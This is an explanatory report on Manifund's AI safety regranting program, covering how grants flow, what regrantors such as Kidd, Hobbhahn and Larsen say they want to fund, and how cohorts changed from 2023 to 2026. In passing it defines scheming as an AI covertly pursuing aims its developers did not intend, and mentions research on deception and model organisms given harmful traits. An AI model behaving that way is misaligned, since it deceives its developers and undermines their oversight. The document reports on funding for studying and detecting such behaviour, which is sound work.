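# Manifund's AI safety regrantors: what they say they want to fund and what they funded

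## What is a regrantor page, and how does the money behind it work?

Manifund (formally Manifold for Charity) is a US charity that runs manifund.org, a website where people publicly ask for money for charitable projects and donors publicly respond. When it launched its regranting program in 2023, it described itself as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Most of the money it sent to projects that year went to AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

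In regranting, a donor delegates a budget to an individual expert, called a regrantor, who chooses the grants alone, subject to Manifund's review. Each grant from that budget is called a regrant. Each regrantor has a public profile, called a regrantor page, which describes who they are, sometimes says what they want to fund, and lists the payments they have made. To compare the description with the payments, readers need to know how the money moves and what each part of the page is useful for.

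In July 2026, the dashboard in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,400 per grant on average. By November 2026, Manifund counted $5.64 million given through regrantors, out of $18 million given to projects in total. The rest came through open fundraising, where donors pick projects themselves, and smaller experiments with prizes and investment.

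### Where the model came from

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund said in its 2022 announcement that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, so it would give discretionary budgets to part-time grantmakers with their own networks. It invited 21 people at first, typically giving each between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The regrantors had to come up with ideas and deal with recipients themselves. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable status, and arranged payment if they approved it. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and it did not plan to publish their names.

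FTX collapsed that November. In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen says that in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would run the same kind of program and introduced it to a donor. Manifund agreed, but unlike the Future Fund, it made regrantors' names and grants public and did not pay regrantors. When asked about pay in the comments on the launch post, Manifund replied that a fair scheme was hard to design and that the Future Fund's may have created bad incentives.

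### One grant, from donor to recipient

A small grant that Adam Gleave made in 2023 shows each step. Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research.

Donors first give money to Manifund. They can let Manifund divide it among regrantors, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new one, according to Manifund's 2025 announcement. After that, they have no say over individual grants. Manifund says in the FAQ of *Ways to give* that it doesn't offer donors a veto because the extra coordination would take effort from everyone without improving the grants much. Gleave's budget came from an anonymous donor called "D", who had picked which regrantors got the largest budgets.

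The regrantor then looks for something to fund, among people they know or among the proposals that anyone can post on the site. Gleave already knew Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, having supervised him during a 2021 internship. In *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, Farrugia-Roberts asked for $10,530, six weeks' salary at an annual rate of $91,260, to write a literature review of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn.

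Gleave committed the full amount and posted a grant comment, the regrantor's public explanation of a grant. His comment had headings for points in favor, reservations, how he settled on the amount, and conflicts of interest. He argued that a good introduction would save many researchers time, but he doubted that the theory would produce useful results. He compared the salary with PhD stipends and pay at research non-profits, and disclosed the internship and a continuing collaboration.

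Manifund then checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its charitable mission. Chen replied to Gleave's reasoning and approved the grant. After approval, the money moves into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it from there. A November 2026 copy of Farrugia-Roberts's page shows several such withdrawals from later projects. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. By 2025 it was offering, where necessary, to get the money into the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

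In 2024 Farrugia-Roberts reported that he had only a sketch of the review, and he called the project a failure. He still used the six weeks productively, replicating an experiment that grew into a co-written research paper and teaching other researchers to use Google's free AI chips. He had originally pitched Gleave a broader plan, to fill a gap between jobs with useful alignment research, and Gleave built the write-up around the part he liked best. So a grant's title and comment are good evidence of what the regrantor hoped to fund, but weaker evidence of what the recipient did.

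### The rules, old and new

Manifund has reworded its rules at least once. One version was online in March 2025. Another comes from a copy stored in January 2026, but Manifund probably wrote it earlier, because it describes the program much as Manifund did in 2023 and lacks the later emphasis on AI safety.

Both versions allow grants to registered charities and individuals, and to for-profit companies after due diligence. Neither restricts which causes the grants can support. The older version banned donations to political campaigns. By March 2025, Manifund did "not generally permit" donations to campaigns or lobbying, which adds lobbying to the rule but leaves room for exceptions.

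In both versions, Manifund can veto any grant for any reason. Manifund wrote in the earlier version that it would "strongly defer" to regrantors' judgment, and in the March 2025 version that it expects to "often defer". It more clearly tightened the rule on regrantors funding their own projects. They could once do this under closer scrutiny, but the new version allows it only "in certain circumstances", applies a stricter bar, and generally stops regrantors from paying their own salaries.

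For each grant, Manifund publishes who gave the money, who received it, the amount, the project, and the regrantor's write-up. At the launch, some readers worried about sensitive details such as medical expenses, and Chen guessed there was a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. The disclosure rule was unchanged in March 2025. Manifund tells people with grants unsuited to publication to apply to other funders, so the record omits whatever a regrantor supported privately or through a day job at another funder.

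*Ways to give*, whose example grants date from 2023, describes a 5% fee that Manifund takes from donations. Manifund argued there that charging a fee tests its usefulness better than raising money separately would. By the 2025 announcement, the 5% had become an extra contribution that Manifund asks large donors to make on top of the budget. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* repeats the request without limiting it to large donors.

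In 2026 Manifund invited people to become self-funded regrantors if they had at least $50,000 of their own to give. They choose the grants, and Manifund handles the agreements and bank transfers. Manifund also encourages them to fund for-profit companies through investments and loans, with any proceeds generally going back into the regrantor's account. This arrangement stretches the definition of a regrantor, because the donor and the regrantor are the same person. Their payments therefore reflect their own wishes more directly than payments from a delegated budget do.

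### What is on a page, and what it can prove

The top of a regrantor page shows a name, the label "regrantor", a one-line biography and a set of balances. The charity balance is money the regrantor can only give away, and the cash balance is money a user can withdraw. Pending offers are commitments that have not yet gone through. A 2025 copy of the page of Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research consultancy Arb, shows a total of $89,500, made up of $85,000 in charity balance and $4,500 in pending offers. Balances are reliable only for the day the page was copied.

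Below that comes the statement, under the heading "About Me". Regrantors write it themselves, put no date on it and can replace it at any time. Some name priorities, as Leech does. Gleave's is a career summary, with his doctorate at Berkeley and his two years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and contains nothing about what he wants to support. A statement like his cannot be matched or contradicted by any payment. Where regrantors do name priorities, a few terms recur:

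- Evals are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous.
- Scheming is an AI system covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.
- Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained AI model ("mech interp", for mechanistic interpretability, is the branch that tries to reconstruct the computation in detail).
- AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI.
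- Field-building means training, events, workspaces and career support meant to bring more people into AI safety.

Grant comments are the best evidence of why a regrantor funded something, and they often include reservations that the payment alone doesn't show. Gleave gave $10,000 so that two researchers could work alongside colleagues in Montreal, though he wrote that he was skeptical of their research direction. He funded it because the grant was cheap for the months of in-person work it bought, and because enough other people were excited about the idea. He also gave $50,000 to Timaeus, a group applying singular learning theory to AI safety. He praised how well the team worked, but warned readers not to defer to him on the research, which he had not studied in depth. He disclosed that he advised the group informally and that its founder rented space from his organization. Gleave was not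 endorsing either research agenda with these grants. Manifund encourages comments, but some grants on the dashboard have none beside them, including one of $30,000.

The payment record lists money received, granted and returned. It is the most reliable part of the page because each line corresponds to a movement in Manifund's accounts. However, it leaves out proposals the regrantor read and declined, so it cannot show how selective they were. It also gives relative dates, such as "7 months ago", so anyone reading a saved copy needs to know when it was saved to work out when a payment was made.

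### Gleave's two budgets

The stored copy of Gleave's page is dated May 2026, but its content is from about late 2024. It lists a travel grant for ICLR, a machine-learning conference held in Vienna in May 2024, as six months old. The payment record is below, with the oldest entry first.

| Entry | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|
| First budget | $400,000 | |
| Literature review on singular learning theory | | $10,530 |
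| Research on automatically finding circuits inside AI models | | $25,000 |
| Returned to Manifund | | $364,470 |
| Second budget | $225,000 | |
| Travel to ICLR | | $1,500 |
| Travel to another conference, ACM FAccT | | $1,650 |
| Timaeus | | $50,000 |
| Two researchers' stay in Montreal | | $10,000 |
| AI safety communications strategy and a career transition | | $38,952 |
| Left in the account | | $122,898 |

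Gleave granted $35,530 of the first $400,000, or about 9%, and the other $364,470 went back. He had granted $102,102 of the next $225,000, a little under half, when the copy was made. He would rank near the top of the 2023 group by budget but far lower by money granted. Adding the two deposits would also be misleading, because some of the same dollars may be in both. The return and the second deposit fall in the same month, which looks like Manifund closing one allowance and opening another.

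The $364,470 that Gleave did not spend was not necessarily real money left idle. Manifund explained in its review of 2023 that the five largest regrantors had maximum budgets of about $400,000 each, drawn from a shared pool of $1.4 million. Those budgets add up to about $2 million, more than the pool held, so part of each was only permission to spend on a first-come, first-served basis. Much of the pool looked likely to go unspent until the last weeks of the year, when several regrantors sent in recommendations at once. The recommendations totaled more than Manifund had, and it rejected two grants that it would otherwise have approved.

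Manifund named Gleave as one of three people who used up their remaining budgets in that rush, but the only grant in his payment record from around that time is the $25,000 one. He may have made one of the rejected recommendations; Manifund did not say who made them. Where a retrospective and a payment record differ like this, the payment record is the better guide to what the regrantor funded.

Gleave has since stopped regranting. By November 2026, an online Manifund directory had replaced his one-line biography with a notice that he is no longer active on the platform and cannot answer emails about grant applications. He made none of the 146 grants that Manifund lists for April 2025 to June 2026. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 Manifund wish list, includes him among the past regrantors Manifund hopes to fund again.

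## What do regrantors say they want to fund?

Some regrantors publish requests detailed enough to base a proposal on. Others list a few topics, and many, such as Gleave, give only a biography. Of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, at least four have publicly named subjects they want to fund: Gavin Leech, Marius Hobbhahn, Thomas Larsen and Lisa Thiergart. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor since 2023, has published the longest set of requests.

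### Ryan Kidd's priorities and requests

Kidd is chief executive of MATS Research, which runs a program pairing new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the November 4, 2026 copy of his page, Kidd names three general priorities:

- Neglected technical work that makes AI safer without making it much more capable, especially where companies have little commercial reason to do it soon.
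- Democratic ways to monitor and regulate "black-ball" technology, mainly in AI and synthetic biology. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means an invention that would, by default, destroy the civilization that makes it.
- Layers of defense against AI accidents and misuse, pandemics, war between great powers, and totalitarianism.

He then lists eight requests for proposals, meaning public descriptions of work he wants people to apply to do:

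- AI safety PhDs, particularly exploratory research that connects theory with experiments on machine-learning models. He links to a list of possible supervisors.
- An advisory service to help prospective PhD students choose a supervisor and a topic.
- Critical examination of the field's macrostrategy, its big-picture view of how advanced AI will arrive and what would make that go well. His models are two prize contests, one from the funder Open Philanthropy and one from the Future Fund.
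- Ways to find and develop "Connectors" outside universities, such as contests, long-term mentoring, or a revival of an earlier program called Refine.
- Workspaces for AI safety in AI hubs other than London and the San Francisco Bay Area. He suggests Japan, France and Bangalore.
- Start-up incubators, including for companies that sell evals, interpretability tools or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).
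- Projects that establish and publish what experts agree on about disputed macrostrategy questions, through surveys, interviews or the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds.
- New non-profits. He gives 12 existing organizations as examples, among them Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research.

Six of the eight requests are for field-building, and the other two concern macrostrategy. None is for a particular technical result or policy, although technical work and governance come first among his general priorities. An applicant with a governance project could point only to that general priority or to the one policy organization among his 12 examples.

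Kidd explained some of these requests in his grant comments. In 2024, he described Connectors as people who bridge exploratory theory and experimental science, and who sometimes start new lines of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months of development, while MATS, his own program, lasts 10 weeks and mostly selects people to suit its mentors' existing projects. He is therefore asking others to build a program that develops Connectors better than MATS does. In early 2025, he argued that shared offices had a strong record of producing new organizations, citing METR and Apollo Research. He also thinks the AI safety field should grow 10 to 100 times larger over the next 10 to 20 years, which helps explain why so many of his requests are about bringing people in.

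Kidd doesn't say how much he would grant for any request or how to apply. His balance on the day of the November copy was $60,000, plus $5,000 in pending offers. Gleave put American PhD stipends at about $50,000 a year in 2023, so Kidd could have paid for little more than one year of one student's PhD. His list is probably more useful as an agenda for the field than as an offer to fund whole projects.

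Kidd's requests barely changed between January 2025 and November 2026. By April 2025, he had added one more incubator as a model and the 12 example non-profits. He made no further changes to the requests, though he updated his job title and the full name of MATS on the same page. He still seems to stand by the requests, because his Effective Altruism Forum profile directed readers to the page in October 2026.

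According to that profile, he joined the board of Catalyze Impact, one of the incubators he cites as a model, in 2026. In a comment on the forum, he supports creating a "GiveWell for AI safety", a reference to the charity evaluator, and says he would fund one if he did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

### Marius Hobbhahn's short instructions

Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for risks such as scheming. He tells applicants less than Kidd does about what the field needs, but much more about how to get a grant. In the November 28, 2026 copy, he asks for evals of any kind and for work related to scheming, which can include evals, demonstrations and model organisms (AI models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it). He prefers small independent projects, short exploratory grants and top-ups to existing work, and he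 will pay for salary and computing.

He describes three projects he might fund. In the first, a master's student gets $3,000, or roughly $23 an hour, to spend ten hours a week for three months building evals with Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and aims to release them publicly. In the second, a researcher spends two months full-time on a model organism that extends any paper from the past two years by Owain Evans, who studies unexpected behavior in language models. The third is an extra $5,000 for computing for a project approaching a deadline at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

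Applicants can email him to check whether he is interested before creating a Manifund project page, or create the page first and then email. He warns that a reply may take about a week. He asks for very concise applications because he intends to spend less than five minutes on each grant. His comments suggest that he does keep his reviews short. He wrote of one project that he had not checked the person running it or read anything beyond the public description.

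In the April 2025 copy, his usual range was $1,000 to $10,000, and he took applications through a web form. By November 2026, he had raised the upper limit to $20,000 and replaced the form with email. A development version of the site with payment data from about mid-2025 still has the old limit and the form, so he probably made both changes after that. In every copy, he allows larger grants in rare cases and lists the same topics and example projects. In a grant comment from around December 2025, he described the purpose of his budget more narrowly, as funding individuals who work on scheming.

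### Short lists of topics

Thomas Larsen works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. He makes the most specific governance request on Manifund. In the December 1, 2026 copy, he says he wants to support talented people early in governance careers, whom small sums could help, and established think tanks that would like to work on AI safety.

In the near term, Larsen is interested in transparency measures for companies building the most advanced AI. He argues that these would help governments understand what is happening and make it harder for a company to secretly pursue an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He thinks that once society is more alarmed, there should be an international treaty against building superintelligence, so he would like to see work on methods for verifying that countries comply and on agreements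 that could become politically viable. Larsen wrote this statement before he made any grants. It was still posted in December 2026, when his payment record showed that he had given away the full $100,000 he had received.

Thiergart published her request on another website, the discussion forum LessWrong. In *lisathiergart's Shortform*, from April 2025, she announced a budget of up to $100,000 for the year and linked to an application form. She wanted two kinds of neglected work:

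- AI security, especially research on how to reach "security level 5" (SL5), prototypes of the components it would need, and hardware security. SL5 is a standard of protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.
- Technical AI governance, including export controls, compute governance (oversight of AI through the chips it needs) and flexHEGs, which are mechanisms built into hardware to verify or enforce rules about how people use the chips.

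Manifund's directory describes her as director of the SL5 Task Force, so her request is close to her own job. She is therefore unusually qualified to judge applications, but she is also likely to know or work with many of the applicants. The same directory lists Keri Warr as "especially excited to fund any frontier AI Security efforts", though it is unclear whether Warr is a regrantor.

In his latest available statement, from June 2025, Leech said he was most interested in technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), control (preventing harm even if alignment fails) and security. He also wanted to fund macrostrategy and coordination, for example something like his own *Shallow Review*, an annual survey of AI safety research, "but better". In a more recent grant comment, he called the review an important resource for newcomers and for making sense of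 the field. He said his team had tried using AI to generate its categories the year before, but the result was "extremely lacklustre", and he expected that people would again have to do much of the work by hand.

Ethan Perez, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic, has the broadest statement. In the November 30, 2026 copy of his page, he says he is interested in "anything related to making AI go well", including safety, policy and welfare. He doesn't say whose welfare, but in a grant comment that year he was excited about evals of how AI models handle animal welfare questions. An older copy, from before his page labeled him a regrantor, contains only a biography. His payment record listed $150,000 in regranting deposits and $150,000 in grants, so he too seems to have had no regranting money left when the newer copy was made.

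### Two statements about how to choose

Marcus Abramovitch, who helps run a cryptocurrency hedge fund, says in the November 26, 2026 copy that people solve problems by working on them directly rather than by theorizing for a long time. He thinks effective altruists are too afraid of downside risks, and that smart people with good values and the right incentives matter more than a good starting idea. He considers himself a very good judge of people, and says he will fund applicants he knows to be capable even when he can't fully assess their research.

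He is also the only one of these regrantors who says at length what he doesn't want to fund. He would much rather pay for direct work on detecting deception in AI systems than for someone to learn safety research skills, for an organization that teaches researchers how to reason, or for the promotion of AI governance. He would rather fund a group building refuges on islands than a person doing a year of research on a laptop. Applicants could use this to rule themselves out, which is hard to do with a statement like Perez's.

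Abramovitch considers AI the greatest existential risk, but he worries more than most effective altruists about engineered pandemics, bioweapons and nuclear catastrophe. He is also concerned about animals, including insects if they are sentient, and about humanity locking in values that would cause them to suffer. He also leads the Falcon Fund, which, according to Manifund, makes early-stage grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week and has a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals.

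In a 2024 comment, Kidd disagreed with Abramovitch and argued against aligning early transformative AI with the interests of nonhumans. He wanted to first prevent catastrophe and keep AI correctable by democratic institutions, then work out what is best for other species. About a year later, Abramovitch wrote that he found it hard to imagine a good future in which AI doesn't value all sentient life.

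Nuño Sempere, co-founder of Sentinel, a team that watches for possible global catastrophes, lists many ideas below a warning that they are notes for a previous regranting program. In the November 28, 2026 copy, he considers grants for forecasting, particularly experiments, for non-AI work on the long-term future, and for Spanish- and German-speaking communities. He names the Spanish-language group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales as a possible recipient of a large share.

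He also suggested unusual ways to pay people, such as betting that someone can't do a difficult thing and losing the money if they succeed, or offering bounties that cost the applicant nothing if they fail. He considered giving applicants detailed feedback, which he thought other funders were too busy to do, and using prediction markets to help evaluate grants. But he began the notes by saying he didn't yet know what he would do with the money, and he thought $50,000 was not very much. The notes record what he was considering at the time and are not an open call for applications.

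### Pages that name no interest

As of November 24, 2026, Becker's entire statement was that his background is in economics and AI research, and he had $99,164 left to give. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had $69,225 left and no statement. Both had more left than Kidd, so regrantors with money to give don't necessarily explain what they want to fund. A moderator had recently removed a comment from Nanda's page, noting that Manifund asks people not to post donation requests on regrantors' profiles. Lauren Mangla, chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, had a blank "About Me" section and no money left in May 2026.

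For two others, only grant comments are available. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, thinks a lot of progress can be made in theoretical research and agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are at a basic level. He offered to consider giving $5,000 to $10,000 to a fellowship in that area if its organizers could attract strong candidates, and said he cared more about clear thinking than technical skill. Tristan Hume, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, praised MATS and the people he met there. These comments show some of their preferences, but they were responses to particular projects rather than general invitations to apply for funding.

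The full pages of Thiergart, Tamay Besiroglu, Alexandra Bates, Evan Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Renan Araujo were inaccessible, so this section may omit interests listed there. The one-line biographies in Manifund's November 2026 directory mostly give jobs. Araujo's, "Field-building and research to make AI safer", comes closest to a funding interest. An older list gave only his position at a research organization. Aidan O'Gara, another of the first ten regrantors for 2025, does not appear in the directory.

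### Interests by subject

The table lists interests that regrantors stated in general terms on their pages or, in Thiergart's case, on LessWrong. It leaves out preferences that appear only in grant comments.

| Subject | Who asks for what |
|---|---|
| Technical safety | Kidd: neglected safety research<br>Hobbhahn: evals and scheming<br>Leech: alignment, control and security<br>Thiergart: AI and hardware security<br>Abramovitch: detecting deception<br>Perez: AI safety in general |
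| Governance | Larsen: transparency, treaties, think tanks<br>Thiergart: chips and export controls<br>Kidd: democratic oversight of dangerous technology<br>Perez: policy in general |
| Forecasting | Sempere: experiments in forecasting (old notes)<br>Kidd: expert consensus, partly through forecasts |
| Field-building | Kidd: PhDs, mentoring, workspaces, incubators, new non-profits<br>Larsen: early-career governance people<br>Sempere: Spanish- and German-speaking communities (old notes) |
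| Other | Kidd: macrostrategy, pandemics, war, totalitarianism<br>Leech: macrostrategy and coordination<br>Abramovitch: animals, biological and nuclear risks, refuges<br>Perez: welfare<br>Sempere: bets, bounties, non-AI longtermism (old notes) |

Four regrantors explicitly ask for governance work, but an applicant in late 2026 would have had fewer options. Larsen and Perez appear to have spent their budgets, and Thiergart's announcement covered only 2025. The fourth is Kidd, whose eight specific requests don't mention governance. Hobbhahn and Sempere don't ask for governance work, the closest Leech comes is asking for "coordination", and Abramovitch says he is less interested in promoting governance.

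Even fewer regrantors ask for forecasting, and only Sempere does so directly, in his old notes. Kidd wants expert consensus on macrostrategy and cites as one model the Existential Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes. He wrote in a 2024 grant comment that accurate forecasts are essential to good decisions, but he hasn't requested forecasting separately. Larsen doesn't ask for forecasting, although his organization is best known for a forecast. In a 2025 comment on a free speech project, Abramovitch approved of its organizers choosing something "tractable and tangible" over forecasting research.

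## How did the cohorts and their priorities change from 2023 to 2026?

Manifund began in 2023 with a few large budgets and funded causes ranging from AI safety to pandemics. By 2025 it described its regrantors simply as AI safety experts and gave each at least $100,000. The mix of causes it funded probably changed less than this description, because technical AI safety already received about three-quarters of the money Manifund sent out in the first year.

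| Year | Money | Regrantors | Budgets | Announced scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.9 million to start | 14 at launch, 16 over the year | Up to about $400,000 for five, about $50,000 for eleven | AI safety, governance, forecasting, biological risk, effective altruism infrastructure |
| 2024 | About $1.2 million granted (estimate) | No published list | Mostly unknown | No separate announcement |
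| 2025 | $2.25 million raised at announcement | Ten announced, thirteen later | $100,000 or more | AI safety |
| 2026 | Targets of $2 million and $5 million | Wish list of 34 | $50,000 to $200,000 proposed | AI safety, with more policy, advocacy, AI welfare and forecasting |

### 2023: five large budgets and eleven small ones

Manifund launched the program with $1.5 million from the anonymous donor D and smaller grants from funders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It asked for proposals in the five areas in the table. The last, "EA meta", means work that supports the movement. Manifund said it had picked regrantors who cared most about preventing global catastrophes, but it left them free to fund any cause.

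In its review of the year, Manifund named four of the five people D picked for large budgets: Gleave, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The fifth was almost certainly Tristan Hume, because he gave $150,000 to MATS, three times a small regrantor's budget.

Manifund chose the other eleven and funded their budgets mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. It called this "hits-based delegating", meaning it backed many people with little or no grantmaking record and hoped that some would be very good at it. Kidd, Joel Becker, Nuño Sempere and Renan Araujo joined this group after the launch. Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website, had budgets of $50,000 each. One reader objected that Weinberg was inexperienced and was Chen's partner. Chen replied that they had since married, and that the two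 budgets were mainly for testing the site as its users would.

Regrantors with small budgets supported 41 grants from a pool of $400,000, while the five with large budgets supported 15 from $1.4 million. Manifund's explanation was that D had picked very busy people with excellent credentials, and that $400,000 wasn't enough to make active grantmaking worth their time. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, he and Marcus Abramovitch each got an extra $50,000 that summer as a reward for the grants they had started. Early in the program, Manifund had guessed that it could productively give away $10 million by the end of the year, but finding regrantors with time to spend the money was harder than that guess implied.

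Four of the five announced areas received little money. Of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023, $1.57 million went to technical AI safety, $112,000 to AI governance and $97,000 to biosecurity. These categories overlap, and the total includes some money from other donors and prize programs. Forecasting got $76,000, mostly through prize rounds unrelated to regrantors. Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialized in biosecurity, gave $41,700 to a project preparing a proposal to the UK government on detecting pathogens and on disinfecting air with far-ultraviolet light.

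The largest grants also went to technical work. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000, in two payments two months apart, for computing and other costs of research projects that Perez was mentoring. Apollo Research got $335,000 from Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch. MATS raised $190,000, including $150,000 from Hume, and Timaeus got $143,000 from four regrantors. Together, these four projects received about half of the money Manifund sent out that year.

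### 2024: no list, and a few large grants

Manifund does not seem to have published a list of members or budgets for 2024. D had said in September 2023 that they might renew the program, but it is unclear whether they did. Manifund had pitched other funders without success and described fundraising as the main constraint on regranting.

An undated Manifund directory is the best evidence of the membership. It first lists 16 people who appear to be the 2023 regrantors, along with Nanda, who was making grants by 2024. The only individual budget on record for this period is Gleave's second one, which was $225,000.

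Regrantors gave an estimated $1.2 million from January 2024 to March 2025. This figure has to be calculated by subtraction. Regrantors had given $5.1 million in total by July 2026, including about $1.9 million in 2023 and about $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. Rounding could move the estimate by $100,000 or so.

In January 2024, Hendrycks made one of the largest grants of the period, giving $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to write about 3,600 questions testing whether a model has knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The questions became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Manifund calls it the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in "unlearning", the study of how to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. This may be better counted as a 2023 grant,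 since Hendrycks was one of the regrantors who used up their budgets in the last weeks of that year.

Manifund later singled out three other large grants from this period as poor fits for regranting. Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review from spring 2025, discussed them soon after joining Manifund's staff:

- **Epoch AI, $200,000 from Aschenbrenner, to pilot a new AI benchmark.** The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Epoch already had substantial funding, and Richardson worried that benchmarks like this one help companies make AI more capable.
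- **CAIS, $250,000 from Hendrycks, for the publication *AI Frontiers*.** Hendrycks runs CAIS and became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson reasoned that a donor who admired CAIS could simply give to it, whereas regranting is meant to draw on an expert's ability to find other people's projects.
- **SaferAI, $100,000 from Gleave, for general support.** Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced for how fast it was growing.

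Hendrycks disputed his inclusion, saying that *AI Frontiers* was only a couple of weeks old and that the WMDP grant was a fairer example because it was similar and had had time to show results. Gleave defended the SaferAI grant, arguing that very few policy groups had gained traction in the EU and that SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

The three grants that Manifund considered least suited to its model add up to $550,000, nearly half of the estimated total for the model's second year. Chen, who edited the review, said the grants weren't bad, but he noticed that they tended to be large grants to well-funded organizations, each from a single, extremely busy regrantor. He also gave reasons not to treat this as a rule, including that busy people are often busy because they are competent.

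Richardson preferred a much smaller grant from 2024, the $9,000 that Nanda and Kidd gave to Leech's *Shallow Review*. The grant quickly paid for a basic version and helped attract $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. But Nanda was less sure than Richardson that the grant was particularly good, and Leech never made the polished edition for policymakers that the proposal included.

### 2025: ten names, then thirteen

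In its older rules, Manifund said that most regrantors focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. By March 2025, it had added "specifically on AI safety", though regrantors could still fund any cause.

Manifund named ten people at first: Nanda, Lisa Thiergart, Lauren Mangla, Aidan O'Gara, Leech, Hobbhahn, Larsen, Tamay Besiroglu, Richard Ngo and Becker. Only Becker and Nanda had been regrantors before. Thiergart, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had worked on projects or at organizations that earlier regrantors funded.

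Manifund set its selection criteria in response to several problems from the first two years. It wanted regrantors with good taste who could spend at least five hours a month on grants, and it mostly avoided people who already had easy access to other funding. It also wanted a range of locations, employers and subjects (for example, evals, interpretability, policy and field-building). It advised regrantors to make "local, small & fast" grants, usually of $5,000 to $50,000, to people they knew whom other funders had missed.

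The example subjects and the members' specialties were all within AI safety, and nobody on the list had a biosecurity background like Kleinwaks's. The choice of members suggests that Manifund was dropping biological risk, though it never announced this.

Manifund deliberately made an exception to the rule about other funding for O'Gara, a grantmaker at the philanthropic organization Longview. It argued that Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000, and that a separate budget would allow smaller grants and ones that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. But O'Gara made no grants in the 2025 cycle, and Manifund does not seem to have explained why.

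Manifund later said that 13 regrantors had given away $2 million in 2025. These were most likely the original ten without O'Gara, plus Kidd, Abramovitch, Perez and Alexandra Bates. But Manifund's dashboard shows no grants from Thiergart or Besiroglu. It shows grants from 14 people, including Chen, and two of them, Sempere and Isaak Freeman, gave only $100 each.

The funding figures also differ slightly. Manifund had raised $2.25 million "so far" at the time of the announcement, but the dashboard lists a budget of $2.1 million for the cycle. Manifund's 5% contribution could account for the difference, since $2.25 million less 5% is $2.14 million, but donors were supposed to pay that on top of the budget. Manifund hasn't explained the gap.

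Thirteen people with the promised minimum of $100,000 each would account for only $1.3 million, so some must have received more, as Perez did with $150,000. If Thiergart and Besiroglu had each left $100,000 unspent, their combined $200,000 would be about twice the unspent total on the dashboard. Manifund may have moved their budgets to other regrantors, or never paid them in full.

The biggest recipients of the cycle were Forethought ($365,000), which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI; Lyptus Research ($150,000), a new safety group in Sydney; and Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000), which runs LessWrong.

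### 2026: bigger targets, but no announced cohort

With $2 million, Manifund planned to run a similar program in 2026, giving 10 to 15 people $100,000 each to start and adding to the budgets of those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those starting budgets total $4 million, presumably leaving $1 million for increases.

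In a follow-up post, Manifund listed 34 people it would like to have as regrantors, 15 of whom had been regrantors before. Not all of the 34 had agreed to take part. Manifund said that with $2 million it would like to give each of them $50,000, which would spread the same amount over at least twice as many people as the earlier plan.

Manifund said in the same post that many past grants had focused on technical safety, and that it wanted to broaden the program to people thinking about policy and advocacy. It named five such people, including Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has helped pass state AI safety laws, and Michael Trazzi, who organizes protests. It also wanted more people in AI welfare and forecasting. Manifund had included forecasting in the scope it announced in 2023, so it was partly trying to return to that broader scope.

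Self-funding could work against that aim. Manifund hoped that employees of AI companies would pay for part of their own budgets, because many of its best regrantors had worked at these companies and had "taste, but not liquidity — until now". It tested the arrangement with the researcher Leo Gao. By July 2026 Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. If other self-funded regrantors have similar interests, the technical share of the money will grow.

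Self-funding could also involve much larger sums than the delegated budgets. Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF, Manifund's example of a donor using investments and loans, arranged two investments and a loan totaling $1.15 million. By comparison, all the regrantors in the 2025 cycle together gave about $2 million.

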